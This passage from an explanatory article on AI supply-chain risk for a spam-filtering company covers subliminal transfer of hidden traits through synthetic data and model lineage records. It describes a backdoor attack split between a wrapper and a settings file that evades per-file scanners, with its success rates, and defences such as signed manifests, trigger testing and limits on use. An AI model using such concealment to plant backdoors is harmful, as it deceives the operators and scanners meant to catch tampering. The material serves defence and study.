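| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller than it appears. The models also had at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial ones. Still, the results show that using a different base model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Tang and colleagues also point out that in work by Draganov and colleagues, hidden preferences passed between model families through ordinary written answers, which can carry more meaning than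 numbers.

A lineage record should therefore include the name, version and base model of any model that generated synthetic data. Suppose the labelling vendor uses a chatbot to write 5,000 sample newsletters. If the record contains only "vendor file, March", the company can't tell whether the chatbot and its own classifier share a base model. With the fuller record, a validation gate can compare the two base models and hold the file if they match. The record should also include the chatbot's system prompt, because the teacher's preference in the wolf experiment came entirely from its prompt.

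Buyers often can't get this information about the models they download. One indicator in the Transparency Index is whether a developer names the models its own model was derived from, including any teacher model. Stanford CRFM reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on the group of indicators that includes this one.

A buyer with access to the weights may eventually also be able to check a model for acquired traits without seeing the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify these traits from the changes that LoRA made to a student model. The method requires the original base model for comparison, so it could be easier for a company to use on its own fine-tuning than on a supplier's finished model.

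### Files around the model

A model's behaviour also depends on files that aren't used in training, which might include a settings file and the template that turns an email into a prompt. A small program, often called a wrapper, sends the prompt to the model and processes its answer. At the spam company, the wrapper would use that answer to put the email in the right folder. Someone who changed the wrapper could make it deliver every invoice from one sender without changing the model or its training data.

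Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* how an attacker could hide such a change by splitting it between two files. The wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker, and the settings file contains a code computed from that marker with a secret key. When the system runs, the wrapper alters the model's answer only if the marker and code match and nobody has edited the wrapper. A scanner that examines one file at a time may find nothing suspicious in either.

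The researchers tried this with 15 models. In the five main tests, the altered output appeared 91% to 100% of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the change, since accuracy at judging the tone of film reviews fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. When a signature covered the model and software packages but not the wrapper and settings, the altered output still appeared 75% to 82% of the time. Signing all the files together blocks the attack, provided the signer starts with clean copies.

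The experiments used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to an answer, and the attack needs its secret key on the computer that runs the model. An attacker who can persuade a company to run a script it hasn't read may have simpler ways to do damage. Still, the company should hash every file that affects the classifier's answers, including templates, settings and wrappers, and list the hashes in one signed manifest for each release. This takes little work and also protects against simpler changes.

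### What a buyer can do

**Contracts.** A paying customer can ask for information that a developer won't publish. The spam company could require its labelling vendor to accept the audit rights and incident notices that NIST's workshop participants recommended. It could also require the vendor to name any model that writes or labels messages and to keep records of each reader's work for two years. The contract could refer to the dataset provenance standards published by the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies.

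Contracts work less well for downloaded models, which usually come with a fixed licence and no one to negotiate with. A small customer may also have little influence over a large developer. In the EU, a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer's technical documentation is inadequate, according to an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

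The company can run behavioural tests on a model without knowing anything about its training data, but ordinary inputs will still miss a backdoor. If testers guess the trigger, they may need only a few inputs. In the French example, where the backdoor worked on 23.5% of prompts with female names, a dozen such prompts would have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

The company should also test the whole system, with the same system prompt, wrapper and settings that will handle customers' mail. A test of the weights alone would miss a malicious wrapper, and in the wolf experiment a trait almost disappeared under a different system prompt. Some tests can also help check a supplier's claims about lineage. Akgül and colleagues cite research that estimates a model's family from its answers when its records are missing.

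**Limits on use.** A company that can't rule out a backdoor can reduce the harm one would do. The spam company could let the model move messages to the spam folder but not delete, send or forward mail. A separate program could reject any answer other than "spam" or "not spam". The company could also keep its old classifier running and have a person review a sample of the messages the two classifiers label differently, with priority for those that ask for money.

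The company might also decide it doesn't need the downloaded model. Its old classifier may miss a few more scams, but the company can trace every message in the classifier's training data and retrain it in minutes.
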